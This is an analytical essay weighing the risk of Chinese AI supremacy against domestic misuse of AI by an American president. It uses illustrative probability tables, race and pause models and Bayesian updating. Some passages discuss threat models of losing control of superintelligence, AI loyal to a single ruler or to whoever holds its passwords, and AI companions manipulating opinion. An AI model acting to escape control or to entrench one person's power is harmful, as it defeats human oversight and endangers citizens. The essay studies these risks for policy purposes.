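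The Chinese ruler would probably come from the Communist Party, a large organisation with about 100 million members and seven men on its top committee. Xi Jinping has concentrated power in himself, and China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, but the Party existed before him and expects to outlast him. An American autocrat would have had to break the institutions that brought him to office, and might rule with only a few relatives, generals and technology executives. The American case could be worse in this respect. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, who study how autocracies end, have found that democracy is less likely to follow a personal dictatorship than the rule of a dominant party.

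Ideology, by contrast, is a reason to expect the Party's rule to be worse. The Party has an official doctrine, a censorship industry, and years of practice in forcing minorities to assimilate. An American ruler would inherit a population that expects to argue in public, and he might find it easier to keep the appearance of free speech and elections than to abolish them. Nobody knows what he would believe, which makes his rule harder to predict but not necessarily milder. A doctrine can also restrain those who hold it. The Party claims to make the Chinese people prosperous and has to deliver some prosperity, while a ruler whose only aim was to stay in power would have made no such promise.

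Xi has no obvious successor, so a struggle might follow his death and give reformers an opening. American law provides for succession, but a president who had cancelled elections would have destroyed the procedure that made it work. In either country, AI systems loyal to one man might keep following his instructions after he died, or obey whoever held the passwords.

Before lock-in, later reform seems more likely in the United States than in China, because American citizens, judges and officers would remember another system and the states would still have their own governments. Reform is possible in China too. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural inheritance, and its Nationalist Party ran a one-party state there before lifting martial law in 1987 and allowing a direct presidential election in 1996. That transition began under an ageing leader who faced a growing opposition and relied on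 a democratic ally. A ruler with global supremacy would not rely on such an ally and might have little to fear from an opposition.

Amodei describes a further obstacle to reform in either country. An AI companion that had known someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions, leaving them with little wish for reform and willing to tolerate repression that would otherwise make them rebel. Rulers have seldom relaxed merely because they were secure, though some people hope that a ruler who could not lose power would have no reason to police ordinary speech. Such a ruler could also withdraw any freedom they allowed, so it would be worth less than a right.

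The two worst cases are close to the same only if the ruler's power is total. A ruler whose AI never disobeys doesn't need the Party's committees, and American traditions could not stop him. The outcome would then depend on his character, and we know little about that except that anyone who reaches that position has wanted power very badly. If his power is less complete, the differences are large enough to matter. The harm under either ruler would depend on how far his power reached, but an American dictatorship without global dominance would face more people and institutions able to bring it down than a Chinese one would. Someone could reasonably consider the locked-in outcomes equally bad but the Chinese route to them harder to leave.

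### Who is judging

Much of the published case that a Chinese lead would be worse comes from the United States and its allies. Anthropic is an American company, and ASPI exists partly to advise the Australian government. Ryan and colleagues write that AI harms in democracies are usually unintended, while in China they come "by design". That fairly describes biased welfare software, but domestic executive misuse would also be deliberate. *AI safety must mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, published in ASPI's own magazine, The Strategist, fits the comparison better when it warns that democracies could easily build AI systems that centralise power and make online surveillance normal.

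Where people live also changes what they stand to lose. Americans could lose free elections to a president, but would probably keep them under a distant China that demanded only deference. For someone in Taipei, China is the threat to self-government, and a strong America, even a badly governed one, may be the only protection. Uyghurs in Xinjiang already live under the most severe repression of any group considered here. A Canadian may reasonably fear Washington more than Beijing, because so much of Canada's economy and defence depends on the United States. In Gallup's international polling, disapproval exceeds approval for both countries' leadership.

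People can still reason about severity despite these differences. Someone who counts a year of lost freedom equally wherever it happens can correct for part of the bias by swapping the countries' names in an argument. If an American lead would be reassuring because American courts restrain the president, it should stop being reassuring once they no longer do. If Chinese supremacy would be intolerable because foreigners could not vote out the people who set the terms they live under, American supremacy would be intolerable for the same reason, even if the president had won a fair election.

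## Weighing the two risks in a decision

A developer deciding whether to sign a contract doesn't have to settle which danger is greater. It has to estimate how much the contract would change the chance of each, and how bad each would be. Supplying the government is better than refusing if

fall in the chance of supremacy × harm of supremacy > rise in the chance of misuse × harm of misuse.

The rule is based on how much the contract would change each risk, so even an enormous danger doesn't matter to the decision if the contract would not affect it. For example, a developer does little harm by supplying a dangerous president who could do just as much damage with the software he already has.

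In the example below, "misuse" means that a president uses AI to entrench his rule, which makes it comparable in scale with supremacy.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can refuse, supply its models for any lawful use, or supply them under limits it can enforce. All the probabilities are illustrative. The last two columns show the net gain over refusal, in units equal to one percentage point of misuse.

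| Choice | Chance of supremacy | Chance of misuse | Net gain if the harms are equal | Net gain if supremacy is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10% | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Full supply | 9% | 5% | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Supply with limits | 9.2% | 3.5% | +0.3 | +1.9 |

If the two harms are equally bad, full supply is worse than refusal because it lowers the chance of supremacy by 1 percentage point but raises the chance of misuse by 2. This is true even though supremacy is more likely than misuse whichever option the developer chooses. The break-even ratio is 2 ÷ 1 = 2, so full supply is better than refusal only if supremacy is more than twice as bad as misuse.

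Limited supply lowers the risk of supremacy by 0.8 points and raises the risk of misuse by 0.5, so it is better than refusal as long as supremacy is more than about 0.6 times as bad as misuse, the break-even ratio. A developer that accepts limited supply should then compare keeping the limits with dropping them. In this example, dropping them would lower the risk of supremacy by another 0.2 points and raise the risk of misuse by another 1.5, which is worthwhile only if supremacy is at least 7.5 times as bad as misuse.

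The earlier severity totals, also illustrative, put Chinese supremacy at between half as bad and 3.4 times as bad as entrenched American rule. Limited supply is the best option across nearly all of that range, and full supply is never the best. Refusal is best only near the bottom, where China's terms are mild and the American ruler also leads in AI. Someone who expects Chinese supremacy to last for centuries and American misuse to end within decades would use a much higher ratio and might reach a different answer.

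The break-even ratio is more useful than the net gains in the table because people can often judge which of two changes is bigger, and roughly by how much, without knowing either exactly. Nobody can measure a change of 0.2 points, and the uncertainty in the totals is many times larger than that.

### When limits lose

Limits are worth having if they preserve a larger share of the benefit than of the danger. In the example, limited supply keeps 80% of full supply's reduction in the risk of supremacy but only 25% of its increase in the risk of misuse. Different assumptions can shrink, move, or remove the range in which limited supply is the best choice.

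| Assumption | Supremacy and misuse with limits | Benefit kept | Danger kept | Limits are best if supremacy is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.2%, 3.5% | 80% | 25% | 0.6 to 7.5 times as bad |
| The developer can rarely detect a breach | 9.2%, 4.5% | 80% | 75% | 1.9 to 2.5 times as bad |
| The limits rule out most military uses | 9.8%, 3.5% | 20% | 25% | never |
| The government is twice as dangerous | 9.2%, 7% | 80% | 25% | 1.25 to 15 times as bad |

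Compromise is difficult when limits on the model's use are weakly enforced. If the government runs the model on a classified network where the developer can't see what it does, the limits may amount to a promise, and the developer faces nearly the original choice between full supply and refusal. Limits that are too strict can make compromise impossible, because a developer that forbids nearly everything an army wants gives up most of the benefit while still giving the executive a system that its staff may learn to misuse.

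The last row assumes that everything about misuse doubles, so its chance is 6% under refusal and 10% under full supply. If the harms are equal, refusal now beats limited supply, because limited supply adds one percentage point to the chance of misuse and takes only 0.8 points off the chance of supremacy. Doubling the overall chance of misuse matters only because it also doubles the amount that supplying AI adds to it. If the president were twice as dangerous but AI added no more to the danger than before, the original answers would stand.

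### Rival suppliers

If a developer refuses a contract, a competitor may take it. Suppose that rivals would replace 90% of what the developer withheld, on the same terms. Full supply by this developer would then lower the chance of supremacy by only 0.1 points and raise the chance of misuse by 0.2 points. Both effects are a tenth of their earlier size, but the break-even ratio is still 2, so the developer should still refuse if the harms are equal.

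People in the industry often apply this point to only one of the two risks. They say that a competitor would supply the surveillance tools anyway, so their own company adds nothing to the danger, but they claim full credit for defending the country. If a competitor's model is a good substitute for one purpose, it is probably a fairly good substitute for the other.

But rivals' models may not substitute equally well for both uses. Sorting purchased records takes an ordinary model, while finding software vulnerabilities before a Chinese laboratory does may take the best one in the world. If rivals could replace 90% of the contribution to misuse but only half of the contribution to defence, full supply would lower the risk of authoritarian supremacy by 0.5 points and raise the risk of domestic misuse by 0.2 points. It would then be better than refusal even if the two harms were equal. This is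 the best version of the argument from competition, and it favours supplying defensive cyber tools much more than supplying general-purpose analysis to domestic agencies.

The comparison changes if the rival would supply its model without limits. If the developer refused, the chance of supremacy might then be 9.1% rather than 10%, and the chance of misuse 4.8% rather than 3%. If the developer could keep the rival out by offering its own model with limits, the chances would be 9.2% and 3.5%. Compared with refusing, that raises the chance of supremacy by 0.1 points and lowers the chance of misuse by 1.3 points, so it is the better choice unless supremacy is more than 13 times as bad as misuse.

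But the government may buy both models, using the restricted one for most work and the unrestricted one for what the first prohibits, in which case the limits prevent almost nothing. The Pentagon was able to reject Anthropic's two prohibitions partly because it had other suppliers, although OpenAI says its contract also rules out mass domestic surveillance. A limit protects people best when every frontier supplier insists on it or Congress writes it into law, because the executive then can't avoid it by switching suppliers.

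### Export controls and a single national project

Governments can apply the same rule to their own choices. Tighter chip controls slow China and give an American president no new system, but they can still make misuse at home worse if it happens, because an autocrat in Washington with a longer lead would have more power over other countries.

The total probability of an outcome matters when a choice changes how bad that outcome is rather than how likely it is. Suppose controls reduce the chance of supremacy from 10% to 8%, leave the chance of misuse at 3%, and make misuse 30% more harmful. If the two harms were equal to begin with, the controls remove 2 points of expected harm and add 0.9 (30% of 3), so they are worthwhile. If the chance of misuse were 10%, they would add 3 points and do more harm than good.

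Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips freely among its members, denies them to adversaries, and requires members to reject AI-powered repression. The requirement would reduce the danger in small members, which could lose their supply of chips if they broke it. It would do less to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Amodei also says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so it is unclear who would discipline the strongest one.

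A single national project poses a sharper trade-off. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Such a project could pool the country's chips and might be harder to steal from. It would also put the country's most powerful system under one chain of command, and a president would no longer have to worry that a supplier might refuse a request. If the project reduced the chance of supremacy from 10% to 7% and raised the chance of misuse from 3% to 8%, its break-even ratio would be about 1.7. If it reduced the chance of supremacy by only 1 point, the ratio would be 5.

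A centralised AI project could well bring less benefit than its supporters expect. Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme security might put off the best researchers, and that a centralised project would be easier to destroy in one attack. Giving Congress and the courts a real share of control would make the project less dangerous at home, but it could also slow the project down, and supporters usually want a centralised project because it would be fast.

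### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* is the fullest argument that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people at nearly all mental work, would endanger what it is supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman examine two assumptions that supporters of a race have to make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, since otherwise coming second would be tolerable. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally, since otherwise China would have no reason to race. But if both are true, a country that races faces war before it finishes, loss of control when it finishes, and the end of democracy even if it keeps control.

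Katzke and Futerman argue that a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would give whoever ran it the same superiority over everyone else in their own country. That might be a company, a project director or part of the national security establishment, and democracy would survive only if those few people wanted it to. Racing makes this worse because the project has to move quickly and in secret, which leaves the public and its representatives little chance to decide how to govern the system. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could effectively restrain such power. If none could, they write, the best a country could hope for is enlightened despotism.

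This argument is narrower than its title might suggest, because Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the general effort to keep a technological advantage, which they don't oppose. Supplying an existing model to intelligence analysts is not such a race. Anthropic can also reply that *2028* describes a contest with no finish line. That reply is only partly convincing, because the same paper advocates a long lead by the time transformative AI arrives and predicts that AI models will help build their successors.

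One of Katzke and Futerman's examples offers a way to put a number on the domestic danger. In this example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, leading to either Chinese dominance or loss of control. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

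The example leaves out what an American president might do with a system that works. Suppose that in the 90% of cases where the United States keeps control, there is some chance that the president uses the system to end democracy, and that this would be as bad as the other outcomes. If that chance is about 11%, the total risk of going ahead reaches 20%. A supporter of racing who accepts the other numbers therefore has to be at least 89% confident that American institutions would survive a weapon no army could resist. That much confidence is hard to justify when courts have found ICE violating those institutions in dozens of cases.

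The simplest reply from critics is that AI will not give anyone a decisive advantage, which would remove the trap and much of the reason to race. Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong about work at Convergence Analysis, Katzke's organisation, argues that racing could still be harmful in that case. He separates four claims that supporters tend to merge: that AI could confer such an advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough, and that trying is still the best option once rivals react. If the United States can't get it in time, both countries may end up in something like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons and neither side able to win. If a president escaped the checks on his power, the claim that American dominance is good would be false, even if the other three were true.

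Rendall and colleagues count war among the main dangers of racing, but see reasons to doubt that a state would start one to stop a rival's AI programme. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that cyberattacks might not stop the project. Even so, they write, a state might risk nuclear war to deny a rival a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also say a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. None of this weakens the argument about domestic misuse, and they agree that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

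Supporters can also reply that a Chinese superintelligence would be worse for democracy than an American one. Katzke and Futerman accept that American dominance would be preferable if the United States kept its democratic character. The two sides therefore disagree about how likely the United States is to keep it, and the 11% figure is at least an explicit estimate.

### Adding loss of control and war

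The rule should cover loss of control and war, the other two dangers Katzke and Futerman identify, as well as supremacy and misuse. For any choice, one can multiply the change in each danger's probability by its harm, then add the results.

Loss of control can easily dominate the sum. In the worked example, full supply had a net gain of 1.0 when supremacy was three times as bad as misuse. If putting AI into more weapons raised the chance of losing control of it by a tenth of a point, and that outcome were ten times as bad as misuse, the whole gain would disappear. Nobody can estimate such a small change with any confidence. Even its direction is uncertain, because a developer that takes safety seriously might displace one that doesn't. It makes sense to work out the answer without loss of control first, then calculate how large that term would have to be to reverse it.

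The term matters much more in a race, because racing affects how carefully developers build the most powerful systems. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the government treats loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad. But during the Manhattan Project, when some feared that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would sooner accept Nazi rule than risk ending humanity. If China's superintelligence also had a 10% chance of escaping control, holding back would carry a 2% risk of loss of control and an 18% risk of Chinese dominance. Going ahead would then be a mistake if losing control were more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance, even if a president posed no danger.

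The risk of war is harder to include because the same choice can both raise and lower it. Supplying an army with better defences may deter an attack on Taiwan, but a visible American rush to build AI may make Beijing think it has to act soon. Supplying a few models for office work probably does neither.

### Slowing down together

The choice between supplying and refusing assumes that the pace of AI development is fixed. A slowdown could lower both risks if China slowed down too. Legislatures and courts would have more time to write rules for a technology that currently changes faster than they can act, and neither country would gain a sudden advantage.

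Amodei called for something like this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would mainly look for unsafe models, but if their mandate covered it, they could also make it harder for a company to build a secret version of a model for a president.

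Trump was not persuaded. Axios reported that he rejected new guardrails and said the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. Relying on the president offers no protection against a president who misuses AI, even if it would help against an AI that escapes control.

The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and to discuss how to keep humans in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that they had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious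 incidents, but that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

These measures should reduce the risks of war and loss of control. They don't commit either country to slow down, so their effect on supremacy is probably small. They also don't directly address domestic misuse, and that is unlikely to change, because the negotiators work for the two executives whose power at home would be limited. Restrictions on what a president may do with AI will have to come from Congress, the courts, the states or the suppliers.

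Whether a real slowdown is worth attempting depends on how likely China is to comply. Suppose that if both countries comply, the chance of supremacy falls from 10% to 8% and the chance of misuse from 3% to 2.5%. If China cheats undetected, misuse still falls to 2.5%, but supremacy rises to 13%. If the two outcomes are equally harmful, the slowdown lowers the combined risk by 2.5 points when China complies and raises it by the same amount when China cheats, so it is worth trying only if compliance is more likely than not. But if inspectors detect cheating early enough for the United States to resume development, and supremacy rises only to 11%, the combined risk rises by just half a point. The slowdown is then worth trying even if the chance of compliance is as low as 17%.

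Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. A superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence. They borrow the explanation that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often expose secrets a country needs for its security. Civilian and military AI are too entangled for a treaty on AI in general, but Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would stand out. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about the long run, since better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware that no satellite can identify.

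There is also a dispute about whether governments want to cooperate at all. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the threshold would be 50%, and if it were more than 10, a state would do better to race even if it were certain the other would hold back.

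Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the same choice without assuming the answer. Two states each decide whether to pause or race. Racing makes a state more likely to win but gives the winner a 15% chance of losing control, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth nothing if the winner takes everything. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

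C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1.

Here C is the harm from losing control, W is the winner's advantage from 0 to 1, r is the 15% risk, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both states pause. With W at 1, σ at 0.1 and the two states level, the threshold is about 1.6, which means losing control has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival is already racing, a similar formula gives a higher threshold of about 8.9. Between those values, either a joint pause or a race can be stable, and which one happens depends on trust. Below 1.6, both states race.

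The model also raises a problem for Anthropic's claim that talks with China will go best if the United States is far ahead, because a long lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower less willing. If the American chance of winning is 90%, the United States would join a mutual pause even without any fear of catastrophe, because it will probably win anyway. China's threshold, however, rises from 1.6 to about 3.7. Anthropic could answer that the model leaves out bargaining, in which a leader can offer access to its technology or threaten to withhold it. The model also has not been peer reviewed, and its thresholds are not forecasts.

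Critics of a pause tend to have in mind one in which America stops alone. The American Enterprise Institute, which Roussel and colleagues quote, says this would give China an enormous advantage, and notes that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence soon after a prominent call to ban it. This is a good objection to a unilateral pause, but a mutual pause with decent verification carries different risks, as the 17% figure illustrates.

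All these models treat a state as one player with one set of interests, but a president has interests of his own. The danger superintelligence poses to American democracy gives citizens a reason to want restraint, but it might attract a leader who would control the system. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party trying to stay in office may not do what is best for the country. Therefore, the worse the domestic danger is, the less citizens can rely on the executive to negotiate a way out of it.

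Enforcing a slowdown at home creates a similar difficulty. Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block models that fail independent tests for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. An executive with that power could use it to punish a developer that had refused a contract. Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and would limit the power to four named risks. Both safeguards matter, given the Pentagon's designation of his own company. A regulator with some independence from the president would provide most of the safety benefit with less risk of abuse.

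### Common errors

Comparing one side's worst case with the other's typical case can produce almost any conclusion, even among people who agree on the facts. Suppose that nine in ten cases of misuse are reversible, with a harm of 1, and the tenth is a lasting dictatorship with a harm of 100, for an average of about 11. Suppose also that four in five cases of Chinese supremacy have a harm of 20 and the fifth has a harm of 200, for an average of 56. Comparing the averages makes supremacy about five times as bad as misuse, and in the original worked example the developer should then supply with limits. Someone who compares the worst supremacy with typical misuse gets a ratio of 200 and supplies everything. Someone who compares typical supremacy with the worst misuse gets a ratio of 0.2 and refuses.

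Counting a benefit twice is easier to miss. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. But the part of the lead used for safety no longer protects the country from China. If a 12-month lead keeps China from supremacy and American laboratories use six months of it for extra testing, only six months of protection remain. Anthropic likewise expects a lead to keep the Party from setting the rules, relieve the pressure to release models too early, and strengthen America's position in safety talks. A lead can do some of each, but an estimate that includes the full value of all three is too high. A supporter of a contract makes the same mistake by counting "helps America stay ahead" and "prevents Chinese supremacy" as separate benefits, since staying ahead matters here mainly because it prevents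 supremacy.

A developer that assumes the present government is permanent can overestimate or underestimate the risk of misuse. Suppose an agency installs a system in 2027 and uses it for ten years, which lowers the chance of supremacy by 1 percentage point over that time. The system also raises the chance of misuse by 0.3 points for each year under a dangerous president and 0.05 points for each year under an ordinary one. If the two harms are equally bad, a developer that expects ten dangerous years would estimate 3 points of added misuse risk and refuse to supply the system. One that expects ten ordinary years would estimate 0.5 points and supply it. With two dangerous years and eight ordinary ones, the added misuse risk is 1 point, which equals the reduction in the chance of supremacy, so neither choice is better.

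The mistake also applies to China, where Xi was 73 in 2026 and a successor might hold a lead won in the 2030s. In the United States, the date of the next presidential election is fixed, so a developer can write it into the contract. If the contract terms expired soon after each inauguration, the developer could decide again once it knew who would be giving the orders, provided that it could switch the model off.

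## What evidence should change the estimates

A developer that reconsiders its contract after each inauguration has to judge what has happened since the last one. The likelihood ratio determines how far each event should move its estimates. The calculation uses odds, which compare the chance that a hypothesis is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

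new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the event if it is false).

### A worked update

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance (an illustrative figure) that an executive would use AI against the checks on its power if it could. This estimate is about what the executive would try to do, not whether it would succeed. The executive then demands that a supplier remove a contractual ban on domestic surveillance, loses in court, and complies with the ruling.

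| Event | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 10% |
| Demands removal of the bar | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| Loses in court and complies | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 7% |

The demand doubles the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Compliance then cuts them to 2 to 27, or about 7%. The estimate ends below the original 10% because compliance was stronger evidence than the demand.

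If the executive never makes the demand, the estimate should fall from 10% to under 4%, because that would happen 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Some people treat a demand as proof of bad intentions and the lack of one as proof that the government is hiding those intentions. They aren't using the demand as evidence, because they would raise their estimate whether or not it was made.

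### When people agree on the facts

The most debatable number in the table is the 40% chance that an executive with no such plans would make the demand anyway. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds detail to the Pentagon's complaint about Claude's refusals. Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms, and the department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Someone who finds this convincing might expect 70% of well-meaning governments to make the demand. The ratio would then be 80 ÷ 70, and the estimate would rise only from 10% to 11%.

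But Anthropic later fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Someone who gives more weight to the fix might put the figure at 20%, which makes the ratio 4 and the new estimate 31%. The two people's estimates would then differ by 20 points, even if they agree on everything that happened.

Judges have disagreed in a similar way. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the two courts applied different laws to the same facts and record. Much of the split comes from that difference, since one law is concerned with what an "adversary" might do to a system and the other with what "any person" might do. But the courts also disagreed about whether the government was retaliating, and the majority in Washington thought the government was reacting to the company's refusal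 of a contract term.

Arguing about the 40% is more productive than arguing about whether a president is a would-be dictator, because researchers can collect evidence on the 40%. For example, they could find out how often defence ministries in other democracies have accepted similar limits from suppliers.

### Events with a common cause

Multiplying ratios works only if each event adds new evidence. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, the department designated the company a supply chain risk and asked contractors to certify that they were not using its products. If the demand, the designation and the certification requests each had a ratio of 2, they would raise a 10% estimate to 47%. But a department that considers a supplier unreliable might well take the last two steps whatever its plans for surveillance. Suppose that, once Anthropic had refused, the chance of a designation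 was 60% if the hypothesis was true and 50% if it was false, and that the certification requests were then equally likely either way. The combined ratio would be 2 × 1.2 × 1 = 2.4, which would raise the estimate to only 21%.

Violations of court orders are even easier to overcount. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* lists 34 cases in which courts raised concerns about noncompliance, plus at least 740 immigration cases about individual detention. If each of the 740 had a likelihood ratio of just 1.01, multiplying the ratios would raise a 10% estimate above 99%.

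Counting the 740 violations separately would be absurd, because most have the same cause. The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures* reports that petitions against immigration detention rose from 66 in January 2025 to 6,621 in January 2026. An agency facing a hundred times as many cases would break a lot of orders by accident. It makes more sense to treat the violations as one event and ask how likely a government that respected the courts would be to let them go on for so long. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems reasonable, since such a government would have hired more lawyers or detained fewer people.

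Treating related evidence as independent can also inflate estimates of Chinese progress. In October 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each released an improved model. Both companies relied heavily on the outputs of the same American model, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, which relays a report based on unnamed sources. If so, the two releases are not independent evidence that China can reach the frontier without American help.

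### Ten observations

In the table below, "strong" means that the event in the third column has a likelihood ratio above 10, "moderate" means 3 to 10, and "weak" means below 3. The ratios are based on judgement.

| Danger | What to watch | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it | How well it discriminates | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supremacy | Chinese models at the frontier | One matches the best American model for months without distillation | Chinese laboratories fall back when they lose access to American models | Strong | Scores, yes; training data, rarely |
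| Supremacy | Advanced chips | Chinese factories make millions of competitive AI chips with Chinese memory | Huawei misses its targets or runs short of memory | Moderate | Mostly, by taking chips apart and tracking sales |
| Supremacy | Coercion of a neighbour | China uses AI to disable a neighbour's networks and wins concessions | The neighbour recovers quickly and concedes nothing | Moderate | The coercion, usually; AI's part in it, rarely |
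| Supremacy | AI-driven research | Chinese laboratories begin to improve faster than American ones | American laboratories speed up and Chinese ones do not | Moderate | Releases, yes; work inside the laboratories, no |
| Supremacy | Beijing's priorities | The government pools the country's chips in one project | It keeps limiting imports of American chips | Weak | Large data centres, yes; who controls them, less so |
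| Misuse | Final court orders | The president openly refuses to obey one | He promptly obeys one that costs him something important | Strong | Yes |
| Misuse | Autonomous weapons | The government uses them against people at home | Congress bans this and inspectors confirm compliance | Strong | Yes, almost at once |
| Misuse | Independent inspectors | The president removes one who is investigating the use of AI | Inspectors publish damaging reports and keep their jobs | Moderate | Removals, yes; abandoned inquiries, rarely |
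| Misuse | Searches of purchased records | An agency uses AI to compile files on critics | Outside auditors check the searches and find none | Moderate | Rarely, without a leak or a lawsuit |
| Misuse | Contract terms | The government rejects any limit on domestic surveillance | It accepts a limit and outside audits | Weak | Partly, since many contracts are secret |

An event can change an estimate much more than its absence does. Suppose a president who would use AI against the institutions that check him has a 20% chance of openly defying a final court order in a given year, and a president who would not has a 1% chance. Defiance is then 20 times as likely from the first kind of president, so it would raise a 10% estimate that the president is of that kind to 69%. A year without defiance is 0.81 times as likely from the first kind, so it would lower the estimate only to about 8%.

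Lesser violations of court orders vary greatly in what they reveal. In December 2026 Judge Jason Pulliam, a Trump appointee, found that ICE had deported a man despite his order, but he accepted that officials had not meant to defy him. According to The Daily Beast, he would have allowed the deportation if the government had asked. An overworked agency could easily make that mistake. *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case* (Boyle, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which officers rearrested a man a court had released. The government then repeatedly failed to give the judge information about the arrest, and he held three senior officials in contempt. Repeated failures after a warning are harder to explain as accidents.

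Compliance in the worked example was also more straightforward than in most real cases. Fortune (2026) reports that officials eventually backed down in about a third of 31 lawsuits over violated orders.

Dismissing an inspector general, the official who investigates a department from within, is moderate evidence at best because presidents sometimes replace them for other reasons. Ronald Reagan dismissed all of them when he took office in 1981 and later rehired several. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The timing of a dismissal and the subject of the inspector's work therefore matter more than the number dismissed. At least one office was still publishing criticism in December 2026, when the inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security reported that ICE had sent thousands of poorly trained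 officers into the field.

If China coerced a neighbour, that would be only moderate evidence of AI supremacy, because China could blockade Taiwan or cut off a country's trade without advanced AI. The evidence would be stronger if the target had strong defences that failed within hours, or if China's demands went well beyond anything it had won before.

According to The Decoder, Amodei thinks autocracies could use four tools against their own citizens: autonomous weapon swarms, mass surveillance, years of personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. The table leaves out two of them. Outsiders would see the weapons and might eventually learn of the surveillance, but they would have little chance of noticing that a president was getting better advice, or of showing that it had changed anything.

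### Testing whether China depends on distillation

A partial test of the first observation is already under way. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it doubts that the effect will last. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation. If the defences hold and Chinese laboratories still keep pace, the laboratories depend on distillation less than Khan thinks.

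A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because Washington has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the gap could grow to nine months, and cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI has delayed releases because it has fewer chips.

Comparing ByteDance with its Chinese rivals could help to separate the two causes. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation, and admitted that it was falling behind as a result. The new defences against distillation should therefore hurt its rivals more than they hurt ByteDance, while a shortage of rented chips could hurt them all. If the rivals fall back towards ByteDance's level, distillation probably accounted for much of their performance. If they all fall back together, the chip shortage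 is the more likely cause.

The comparison is rough because ByteDance is much richer than most of its rivals, and outsiders can't confirm that it has kept its promise. Distillation is also widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry. A Chinese model that stayed clearly ahead of every American one would be better evidence than any promise, because a laboratory can't surpass the model it copies through distillation alone.

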